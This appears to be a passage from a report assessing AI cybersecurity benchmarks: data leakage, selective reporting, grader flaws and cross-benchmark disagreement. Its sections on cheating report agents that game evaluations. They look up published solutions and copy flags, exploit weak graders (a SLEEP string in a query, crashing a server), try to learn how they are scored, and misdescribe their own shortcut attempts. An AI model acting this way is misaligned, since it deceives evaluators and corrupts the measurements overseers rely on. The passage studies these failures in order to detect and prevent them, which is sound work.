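- Someone tries many versions of the model, or many settings, and publishes the best score.
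- During the test, the agent finds the answer or a way to fool the grader.

Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, keeping the test items private stops a model from memorising them in training, but it doesn't fix a faulty grader.

### Why security tests are exposed

Most security benchmark items come from public records. When the maintainers of an open-source program fix a flaw, they publish the repaired code, and a CVE entry often describes what was wrong. After a CTF competition, players post write-ups of the solutions. *OpenAnt* (2026), which presents a vulnerability-finding tool, argues that the training data of code models probably also includes Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, two public test suites. The answers can be short enough to memorise. In *CyberGym*, the median official fix changes seven lines in one file.

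Exposure to a benchmark also grows with time. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) warns that developers are likely to train new models on a repair benchmark once it is public. A later model could then score higher without being better at repair. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers, found data leakage in all or part of the work in 20, and thought it likely in another 27. They could rate leakage as likely just because the test set was online before the model's training data ended, which doesn't prove that leakage occurred.

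### How much can a leak raise a score?

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of training on test items using CodeT5+, a code model they could train themselves. The model had to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones in three public data sets: Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. They used 60% of each set for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Then they trained five more models per data set, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test items to the training data.

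The score was F1, which gives precision P and recall R equal weight:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Leaking 20% of the test items raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and further leakage raised it almost in proportion.

For a plain percentage score, a simple formula gives a similar result. If a share f of the items leaked, and the model solves a share r of those and a share s of the rest, then

Score = (1 − f)s + fr.

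A model that solves half of the unfamiliar items and all of the leaked ones would rise from 50% to 60% if 20% of the items leaked. If its rival solves 52% and was trained on none of the items, a leak of just 4% to the first model would erase the rival's lead. If both models were trained on the same items, their scores rise together and their order is less likely to change. Contamination is therefore most damaging in comparisons between an old model and a new one, because the test had been available for longer when the new one was trained.

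CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked items ten times, with the correct labels. A commercial model may have been trained on a test item only once, without the label and among a huge amount of other text, so it has probably gained less from each leaked item.

### Signs of leakage in commercial models

In a separate analysis, Evertz and colleagues tested whether commercial models could reproduce text from PrimeVul, which contains real flaws from well-known C and C++ projects. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 the first half of each of 100 commit messages (the notes developers attach to code changes) and 100 functions, and asked for the rest. No model completed any message or function, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 full messages, in case its earlier training was preventing it from reproducing memorized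 text, but this made no difference.

This is good evidence that these models hadn't memorised much of the text. But zero successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and a model may have learned that a function is flawed without being able to recite it. All four models are also well over a year old.

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *CyberGym* did this for four models and found no significant differences. The table adds a 95% interval for each drop in score, calculated from the published counts.

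| Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff | Drop in points, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | −7.7 to 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | 0.0 to 8.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | −5.4 to 5.0 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | −3.2 to 2.4 |

Three of the four models scored slightly higher on the newer items, so there is little sign of a large effect from contamination. But the intervals are so wide compared with the scores that half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score could have come from contamination without this test detecting it.

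Security benchmarks often have few or no items from after a model's training cutoff. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) uses 40 CVEs, and only three of them could serve as post-cutoff items for any of its models with a known cutoff. The newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so it has no post-cutoff items for a model with a later cutoff. Because cutoffs differ between models, *JavaVulBench* (2026) splits its test set separately for each one. A fair ranking of two models would use only items dated after both cutoffs.

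Old and new items may differ in other ways. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) describes a study in which performance could be higher on items from after the cutoff. The vulnerability records had probably changed, since memorisation can't explain that result.

Live competitions provide challenges that no model has seen. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five live CTF events in 2025 and on NYU CTF Bench, which reuses challenges from 2017 to 2023. With up to three attempts per challenge, the models solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty, which the researchers could compare only through rough ratings of whole competitions.

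They also told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the old challenges, and solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. If the runs were independent, this drop is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

The three models ranked in the same order on the old and live challenges, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the ranking is stable even though the scores are inflated. This is weak evidence because the models were within two points of each other on the live challenges, and three equally good models would by chance match the earlier order one time in six.

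For patching, researchers can compare a model's fix with the official one. *PatchBench* (2026) set a threshold of 0.75 for textual similarity. GPT-5.6 Sol passed it with 8.3% of its patches when it saw only the vulnerable code and its immediate context, and with 22.0% when it worked as an agent in the whole project. *PatchBench* treats this similarity as memorisation, but an agent that reads the whole project can also imitate its style, and some short fixes have only one natural form.

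Memorization can't fully explain high patching scores. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that patches pass the crash test more often than they pass the developers' tests. If the models were mostly reproducing official fixes, their patches should usually pass both.

### Training on similar tasks

A developer can train a model on many tasks like those in a benchmark without using any of the benchmark's own items, and much of the resulting gain may be real skill. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a model that, after extra security training, reproduces vulnerabilities in CyberGym with fewer submissions. Manual inspection indicated that the model had become better at constructing inputs that trigger the flaws and had not learned to game the grader.

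The gain can also be specific to the benchmark. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of general chat models. It estimates that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In its experiments, even limited additional arena data produced relative gains of up to 112% on a similar test. It attributes such gains to a better fit with the arena rather than to better models.

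Something similar may explain an early result in *CyberGym*. Three open models trained to repair software bugs in SWE-bench did well on that benchmark but each solved at most 2.0% of CyberGym, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%. The three were fairly small, so size probably accounts for part of the gap.

How much this matters depends on the buyer. Training on old flaws in FFmpeg, a video library, may help a company that relies on FFmpeg but not one with only private code. The same is true of the store of earlier inputs behind TrendAI's 97% on CyberGym.

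### Publishing the best of many tries

Publishing only the best of several results can raise a model's score even if nobody trains on the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a handful of providers could test private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

The top score among the 27 versions is partly luck, as with the best of several prompts. If the versions were equally good and their errors independent, the top score would on average be about two standard errors too high, or about eight points on a security benchmark with 100 items and a solve rate near 20%. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many versions there were.

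Agent settings offer similar choices. *Reveree* (2026) tested four models with four prompting strategies on reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. On the harder of its two challenge sets, GPT-5.4 solved 33.9% of the challenges with the default prompt, but between 27.1% and 45.8% depending on the strategy. The older GPT-5 solved 39.0% with the default and 46.6% with its best strategy.

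*Reveree* lists all these results. A publisher who reported only GPT-5.4's best score and GPT-5's default score would show GPT-5.4 seven points ahead. GPT-5.4 is five points behind when both models use the default prompt, and one point behind when each uses its best prompt.

### Finding the answer during the test

An agent with internet access can look up a published solution, even one that was not in its training data. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, found when it searched its old test records for such cases. On Cybench, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched the text for the format of the secret string and submitted the match.

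CAISI found three successful lookups by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models. These four lookups made up 0.3% of the Cybench records, which is a lower bound because the search may have missed some. A share this small would rarely change a ranking, but the lookups helped only GPT-5 and o3.

Agents can look up solutions far more often when the harness encourages searching. Lee and colleagues gave an agent a web-search tool and had it begin each challenge with a search. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. In the records, they counted 71 attempts to use a published solution, including 63 in which the agent copied the secret string directly. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the answer from it. Some of the improvement may be legitimate, because human players also search for techniques.

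### Graders that accept the wrong result

CVE-Bench has 40 tasks in which an agent must exploit a real flaw in a web application. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied its Agentic Benchmark Checklist to CVE-Bench and found two faults in the grading.

One grading flaw concerned time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The grader only checked whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. The flaw overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

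For another attack, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had received a request, so the agent could pass by sending one itself. When Zhu and colleagues prevented this, success rates fell by 10%.

CAISI found a different shortcut in its own, partly private version of CVE-Bench. GPT-4o was supposed to use a known flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this. Hamin and Edelman estimate that successes of this type make up at least 4.8% of the records.

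Scores for CVE-Bench also depend on the version. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 included fixes based on the checklist. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on version 1.0, using 34 of the 40 tasks. If the model had failed the other six, its score on all 40 would have been 76.5%. How it would have scored on version 2.0 is unknown.

Graders can make mistakes even when the agent isn't taking a shortcut. In CyberGym, an input can pass the crash test by triggering a different flaw from the intended one. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined the 1,286 inputs from GLM-5.3 that had passed. They judged that 89 had triggered the wrong flaw and that another ten lacked sufficient evidence. Excluding all 99 lowered the score from 85.3% to 78.8%, a bigger difference than many of those between models with neighbouring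 scores.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British institute AISI reports that every model it checked sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut in its cyber tests. AISI reviews its records by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. Asking the models isn't a reliable check, since they described their own attempts as wrong less than half the time. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 tried to learn how they were scored. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether this affected a reported score.

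### Closing the shortcuts

Testers can prevent many lookups by restricting internet access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise for security tests in which agents may install software packages and visit sites on an approved list. A complete block would also remove documentation that real attackers and defenders use, so the score could understate what a model can do.

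CAISI also rewrote its instructions, and its CVE-Bench prompt now states that an attempt fails unless the agent uses the flaw described in the task. To enforce such rules, CAISI has language models review the records and people check what the models flag. The reviewing models were more reliable when given the intended solution for comparison.

### Held-out tests and their costs

A held-out test addresses contamination more directly. BB Arena's labs and two of the three parts of the Cyber Index are private for this reason.

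One objection to private items is that outsiders can't check them. CyberGym's developers checked 300 items by hand and reported 96% precision for their quality filter. Ding and Wu later examined all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 of them, such as a description and official fix that pointed to a different flaw from the one in the crash report. They could do this only because the tasks are public. If a private benchmark had as many faults, its owner might never learn of them. CAISI suggests that owners release the records for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest private.

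Every API call also shows the test item to the provider. The provider doesn't receive the answer key, but when its model succeeds, the record of the call contains a working answer. A contract may forbid the provider to train on this material, but the tester can't verify that it complies. A provider's later models may therefore have an advantage over the first one tested.

Testers can limit this by running all the competing models at about the same time, retiring items after a few rounds, and keeping some in reserve for important comparisons. Replacing items takes a lot of work. Yan estimates that 100 new ones would take between 500 and 2,400 hours.

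### Fresh items, altered items and public testing

Newly disclosed vulnerabilities can be cheaper to use than a private collection because new ones are published all the time. But models with later training cutoffs may have seen them, and each batch may be easier or harder than the last. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) used both public and nonpublic vulnerabilities and concluded that it couldn't separate the effect of disclosure from differences in difficulty, scoring and choice of system.

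Benchmarks can also alter known items. *PatchBench* moves vulnerabilities to new places and changes the code around the fix, so a memorised patch no longer fits. The kernel benchmark changes the target address or value on every run, so an agent can't replay an old answer. Collinear AI's access-token task works similarly, and most of the leading agents missed its newly introduced flaw.

A lower score on altered items doesn't prove that a model had memorised the originals, because the change may have made the task harder or the model may be easily confused by unfamiliar details. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that earlier studies consistently found lower scores on altered questions, and calls this a sign of brittleness.

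A public body with no product to sell could run blind tests. NIST launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, on 27 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, and all models face the same criteria. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reports that the first tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

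The programme doesn't yet help anyone choose a security model. Participation is also voluntary, so a provider that expects a poor result can decline to take part. If the public body queries models through their providers' APIs, it also faces the same exposure problem as a private tester. Running the models on its own machines would solve that, but the providers would have to hand over the models.

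### Telling skill from familiarity

A higher score on a known benchmark may come from familiarity, real improvement or both. To separate them, a tester can run the old and new models on both the known items and a fresh set. If K is a score on known items and F a score on fresh ones, the gain that fails to carry over is

(K_new − K_old) − (F_new − F_old).

Suppose the old model scores 40% on known items and the new model scores 60%. If the score on fresh items also rises from 35% to 54%, 19 of the 20 points carry over, and nearly all the improvement is real. If the fresh score rises only from 35% to 38%, 17 of the 20 points don't carry over. The fresh items can be somewhat harder than the known ones, because both models are tested on them, but the comparison becomes unreliable when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

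The comparison also requires many items. With 100 known and 100 fresh items and scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points, or 14 if the two models' results on each item have a correlation of 0.5. Testers should run the comparison before the provider retires the old model.

Finding previously unknown flaws is more direct evidence of skill. *CyberGym* ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, with no description of what to look for. It confirmed 7 new vulnerabilities found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. The models can't have recalled answers that nobody had published, although familiarity could still have raised their scores on the benchmark itself.

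## Does a lead on one benchmark carry over to other security work?

Cisco built Sec-ACE to compare the same models on attack, defence and repair. Its 1,294 challenges fall into four families. The capture-the-flag (CTF) family uses challenges from competitions between 2023 and 2026. In the exploitation family, agents attack live systems with known weaknesses, including the Apache Struts flaw behind the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax. In the defence family, they reconstruct intrusions from Windows records and analyse phishing campaigns. The patching family uses real security advisories from GitHub, about 40 of them for AI software such as LangChain and Ollama.

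Yang and Karbasi report that none of the 28 models leads every family. Antipov (2026) gives the leaders' scores in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, and the CTF score is consistent with the 79% ceiling in Cisco's account. The table adds a standard error for each score, calculated with the usual formula.

| Family | Size | How Cisco grades it | Leader | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
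| CTF | 850 challenges | Exact secret string | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% | 1.4 |
| Exploitation | 229 live systems | Secret string or completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% | 2.2 |
| Defence | 325 questions in 37 scenarios | Answer key | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% | 2.3 to 7.0 |
| Patching | 178 vulnerabilities | A language model compares the patch with the advisory | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% | 3.3 |

The standard error for defence is 2.3 points if the 325 questions are independent, and 7.0 points if a model gets either all or none of the questions in each scenario right. For patching, Cisco also reports whether a known exploit still works on the repaired code and whether the patch passes the project's hidden tests.

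The change of leader is weaker evidence of specialised skill than it looks. Most of the models that do best on defence have no offensive results, so Claude Opus 5.5 may not have been compared with GPT-6 Cyber on attack. The patching family also runs in a different agent harness from the other three, and that harness may suit some models better. GPT-6 Cyber's lead in attack is easier to explain, since OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities.

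The best model can also differ within one kind of work. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) enlarges Collinear AI's repair test to 250 tasks in eight programming languages and ten classes of weakness. The best agent solves 67% of them in one attempt, and no agent is best across all the languages or classes. Some of this variation is probably chance. A class has 25 tasks on average, so a 67% score on one class has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

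Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, also found that the ranking of models changes with the capability tested, in this case for analysts' work. It gives every model the same agent and the same simulated intrusion, then grades seven capabilities, such as judging an alert or writing a detection rule. The graders don't know which model they are marking, and an answer without the necessary tool calls scores at most 6 out of 10. But each capability has only three prompts, all about one incident, so different models might lead on another incident.

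### The case for a single benchmark

A model that is good at one security task may also be good at others, because skills such as reading code, following instructions and keeping track of a long problem help with nearly all of them.

A simple calculation shows when this hope is justified. Suppose each model's score on a task is its general strength plus an adjustment specific to that task. If strength varies between models with standard deviation s, and the adjustments with standard deviation t, the correlation between two tasks is

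s² / (s² + t²).

With s = 15 points and t = 5, the correlation is 0.90. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a model that beats another on one task will also beat it on a second about 86% of the time, so one benchmark would be nearly enough to rank models that vary this much.

Work by Berriche and colleagues appears to strongly support the idea that a lead carries over. They applied principal component analysis to ten models' scores on 23 tasks. This method finds the weighted combination of task scores that captures the most variation, and that one combination explained 95.25% of the variance. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way and don't measure distinct skills.

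The figure probably measures how far the same tasks are hard for different models, rather than whether a lead on one benchmark carries over to another. The table, as they describe it, has one column per model, and they standardised each column by subtracting the model's average and dividing by its spread. This removes the differences in overall strength between models and leaves mostly the differences in difficulty between tasks, which are similar for every model. Under the standard pipeline, all ten models scored at least 66% on SecBench, and none scored above 8.3% on CTI-Bench's task of identifying attack techniques.

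The published scores also contradict the other reading, that one component explains 95% of the variation between the models' scores on these tasks. Across the ten models, SecEval scores have a correlation of only 0.21 with scores on AthenaBench's task of choosing mitigations, and MMLU-CS scores have a correlation of 0.52 with scores on CTI-Bench's task of naming weakness types. These correlations could not both be so low if that reading were correct.

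Comparing individual models gives better support for using a single benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Primus-Merged, a small security model, on all 23 tasks under the standard pipeline. It also beat GPT-5.4 on 20, tied on two and lost only on SecEval, although some of its leads were under a point. Someone choosing by nearly any one of these tasks would have picked Sonnet over either model.

### When similar tests disagree

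CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask models to score the severity of vulnerabilities and to name the group behind an attack. Berriche and colleagues compared how the two benchmarks rank the ten models on each job, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. The rankings differ on two of the six pairs (A and B, C and D) and match on the other four, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The audit uses tau-b, which also adjusts for ties.

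The audit found a tau of 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Without ties, those values would mean that the two benchmarks rank 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. A buyer comparing two models would get conflicting answers more than a third of the time from tests that supposedly measure the same thing.

These values are imprecise. Tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25 for two unrelated rankings of ten models, so the real agreement could be zero or fairly strong. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in scoring, such as whether a test gives credit for naming a related group of attackers. Berriche and colleagues' scores under the standard pipeline give a tau of about 0.5 for attribution.

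Scores on different tests can correlate strongly across a wide range of models but weakly among close rivals. In the formula above, suppose a buyer has already discarded the weak models, so that strength varies by only 3 points among those left, while the task adjustments still vary by 5. The correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.26, and a model that beats another on one task also beats it on the next only about 59% of the time, which is little better than chance.

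Two downloadable models from the audit, Qwen3.6 and the smaller RedSage-Qwen3, each led on a different benchmark. Qwen3.6 won all five tasks of RedSage-Bench, which mostly tests knowledge. RedSage-Qwen3 won five of the six AthenaBench tasks, which mostly require analysis. The largest gap was in choosing mitigations, where RedSage-Qwen3 scored 23.7 and Qwen3.6 scored 3.4. A team that needs mitigation recommendations could easily choose the wrong model if it relied on the knowledge test.

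Berriche and colleagues compared all 253 pairs of tasks and found that tasks with more similar questions tended to rank the models more similarly, with a correlation of 0.52. The subject of the questions therefore explains only part of why rankings differ between tasks. Choosing a benchmark on the same topic as the intended work should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the models will rank in the same order on that work.

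### Combining tests into one index

Averaging several tests is one response to this disagreement, but which model leads can depend on the weights. Qwen3.6 averages 87.3 on RedSage-Bench and 46.4 over the six AthenaBench tasks, while RedSage-Qwen3 averages 84.8 and 52.2. If the two benchmarks count equally, RedSage-Qwen3 leads by 68.5 to 66.8. If every question counts equally, Qwen3.6 leads by 78.6 to 77.9, because RedSage-Bench has 30,000 questions and AthenaBench has 8,100.

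Both weightings are defensible, but neither matches any particular company's work. If one model beats another on every component, the weights can't change their order, so a reader should check for this first. In Booz Allen's September ranking, for example, Grok-4.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both halves of the index.

Epoch AI's index covers about fifteen security benchmarks, but most models have been tested on only some of them, which makes comparison harder. Epoch's general method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as the NIST report does for individual items. In June 2026 the index put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

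That is good evidence of a lead in exploitation, which most of the component benchmarks test. Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence, and it has models turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. Epoch AI itself was unsure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities, because the spike in discoveries after its release could also reflect much higher spending on the search. The index therefore can't show that a company should choose Mythos Preview to investigate alerts.

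Choosing which tests to include in an index also implicitly weights the result. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 hardly separated the two, because both models scored close to the maximum. Most of the lead in the index came from newer, harder tests such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Averaging only the older tests would have made the models look about equal.

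Setting a benchmark's maximum score can require judgement. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, but its developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of them let an attacker run arbitrary code. Epoch AI's index therefore treats 65% as the maximum, so a model that exploits 40% of the set scores about 62%. Epoch AI checked that its results hold for any maximum of 50% or more. The index also mixes results from single attempts with results from up to 16, and some of its scores come from published charts.

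When a job needs several skills in sequence, averaging a model's scores is the wrong way to measure how much of the job it can complete. Suppose model A finds 80% of a company's security flaws and correctly patches 30% of those it finds, while model B finds 55% and correctly patches 55% of those. Both average 55%, but A finds and fixes only 24% of the flaws (0.8 × 0.3), while B finds and fixes about 30% (0.55 × 0.55). A team that writes its own patches would still prefer A because it finds more flaws.

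### What the questions leave out or get wrong

Changing how benchmarks are weighted can't show whether a model has a skill that none of them measure. Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify 2,155 questions, by majority vote, as requiring either knowledge or analysis. In RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, MMLU-CS and SecBench, more than 95% of the questions required knowledge, while most of those in AthenaBench required analysis. Averaging the four knowledge benchmarks would make a score more precise but provide little more information about whether a model can investigate an intrusion.

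The answer keys contain mistakes too. The audit flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and an automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. The checker confirmed errors in the key for 238 questions, cleared 653, and left 107 unresolved. The 23.8% error rate applies only to these suspect questions.

The 238 errors are about 0.5% of the audit's 48,662 questions. The true share is probably higher, because this method can't find an error that most models share. A few wrong answers in the key can matter when the best models score within a point of each other, because a model that answers correctly loses marks to a rival that has learned the same mistake.

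Agent tests have similar faults. Ding and Wu note that CyberGym's developers found 18 official fixes that were incomplete. An input that triggers the intended flaw could still crash the program after such a fix, so the crash test would reject a correct answer. The developers reviewed the affected versions by hand and updated them.

Two tests in the same format may also reward different behaviour. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) checked whether agents got the secret strings in four CTF benchmarks by breaking in or by taking a shortcut. The median agent recovered the string in 87% of runs on a set from Hack The Box and in 79% on InterCode, an older and simpler set. Breaking in accounted for 81% of the recoveries on Hack The Box but only 64% on InterCode. A lead on InterCode is therefore weaker evidence of skill at exploitation than a lead on the Hack The Box set.

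### From planted flaws to real ones

Test builders often plant a flaw so that they know the correct answer. Booz Allen used both planted and real flaws in its September report. According to The Next Web, the models all scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unknown flaw in a large production library. One of the nine analysed the right component but decided it was safe.

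This looks like a complete failure to transfer, but Booz Allen also used much more code for the real flaw, and the extra code may have made the task harder. A better comparison would put planted and real flaws in programs of the same size.

The zero is also doubtful, because the report adds that only Anthropic's models spotted the real flaw and that only Claude Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The published ranking is confusing too. It gives Mythos 74 for vulnerability research and Claude Sonnet 5 zero, but their scores should have been close if every model did well on the planted flaw and failed on the real one. The safest conclusion is that success on a small planted flaw is weak evidence that a model can search a large codebase.

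Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy network by finding paths that its builders hadn't intended, so they probably don't depend on planted weaknesses. However, the network was a test environment, and breaking into a network is a different task from finding an unknown flaw in source code.

Results on defensive work depend heavily on the form of the task. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives an agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and requires it to mark the times of malicious events, without questions or hints. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly marked 3.8% of the events on average. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 answered 93.9% of Kassianik and colleagues' questions about recorded intrusions.

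The two figures come from different models and data, so the form of the task can't explain the whole gap. But a question such as "which account did the attacker use?" reveals that there was an attacker and what to look for, while an analyst facing a quiet network has neither clue. Stronger models have appeared since April, yet the best score on Sec-ACE's Windows threat-hunting questions is still only 64.3%, well below 76.6%, the top score across the whole defence family.

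Benchmarks also usually test the agent working alone, while companies can assign people to direct it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users needed considerable expertise to get good results. A model that scores lower than another on a fully automatic test could do better than it with an expert's guidance.

### False alarms and the people who check them

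The share of a model's reports that are false alarms can rise sharply when it moves from a benchmark to well-maintained software, even if its skill stays the same. Suppose a model finds half the flaws in any codebase and raises one false alarm for every ten files. On 50 files with 231 flaws, the size of DeepsecBench, it would report about 115 real flaws and 5 false alarms, so 96% of its reports would be correct. On 50 files with only two flaws, it would report 1 real flaw and 5 false alarms, so only 17% would be correct.

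Something like this may have happened with curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, but curl's maintainers said this was not many false alarms. After years of checking, curl had few flaws left to find, so even a careful model could hardly avoid a low share of correct reports.

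Later evidence suggests that checking reports has become a bottleneck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing widely used software with its models. By November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed and 1,654 were duplicates. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, but the curl project rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received from Anthropic's open-source scanner.

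VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its counts need careful interpretation. A finding without a fix may still be real, since maintainers have limited time and Anthropic had made only 19.4% of the findings public. Curl is also an unusually hard case. But a benchmark that measures only detection would count every correct finding as a success, even if nobody has time to fix it.

Echo, a company that sells secured software, had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source projects for vulnerabilities within the same framework. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026) presents Echo's account of the comparison. The models raised 446 potential findings, which filtering reduced to 121 distinct issues. The models had rated 45% of these as high or critical, but after testing only 26% deserved that rating.

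Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one of the three projects. Of the 121 issues, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Echo takes this as evidence that each model finds different weaknesses. In Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026), a Palo Alto Networks executive similarly says that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tend to find different types of flaws.

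Echo's counts don't establish this, because chance alone would produce almost the same pattern. Suppose three equally good models each have a one-in-six chance of finding an issue, independently of the others. For every 100 issues that only one model finds, exactly two models would find 20 and all three would find 1.3. Three runs of a single model might therefore have overlapped just as little. Echo would need to run each model several times to show that a second model adds more than a second run.

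Checking a model's findings can cost far more than running the model. The three searches cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, or $355 in total. If a reviewer paid $100 an hour spent an hour on each of the 446 initial findings, the checking would cost $44,600. A model that cut that time by 10% would save the team $4,460, far more than one that was free to run. To compare models on this basis, a benchmark would have to record how long people spend on each report, including the false ones.
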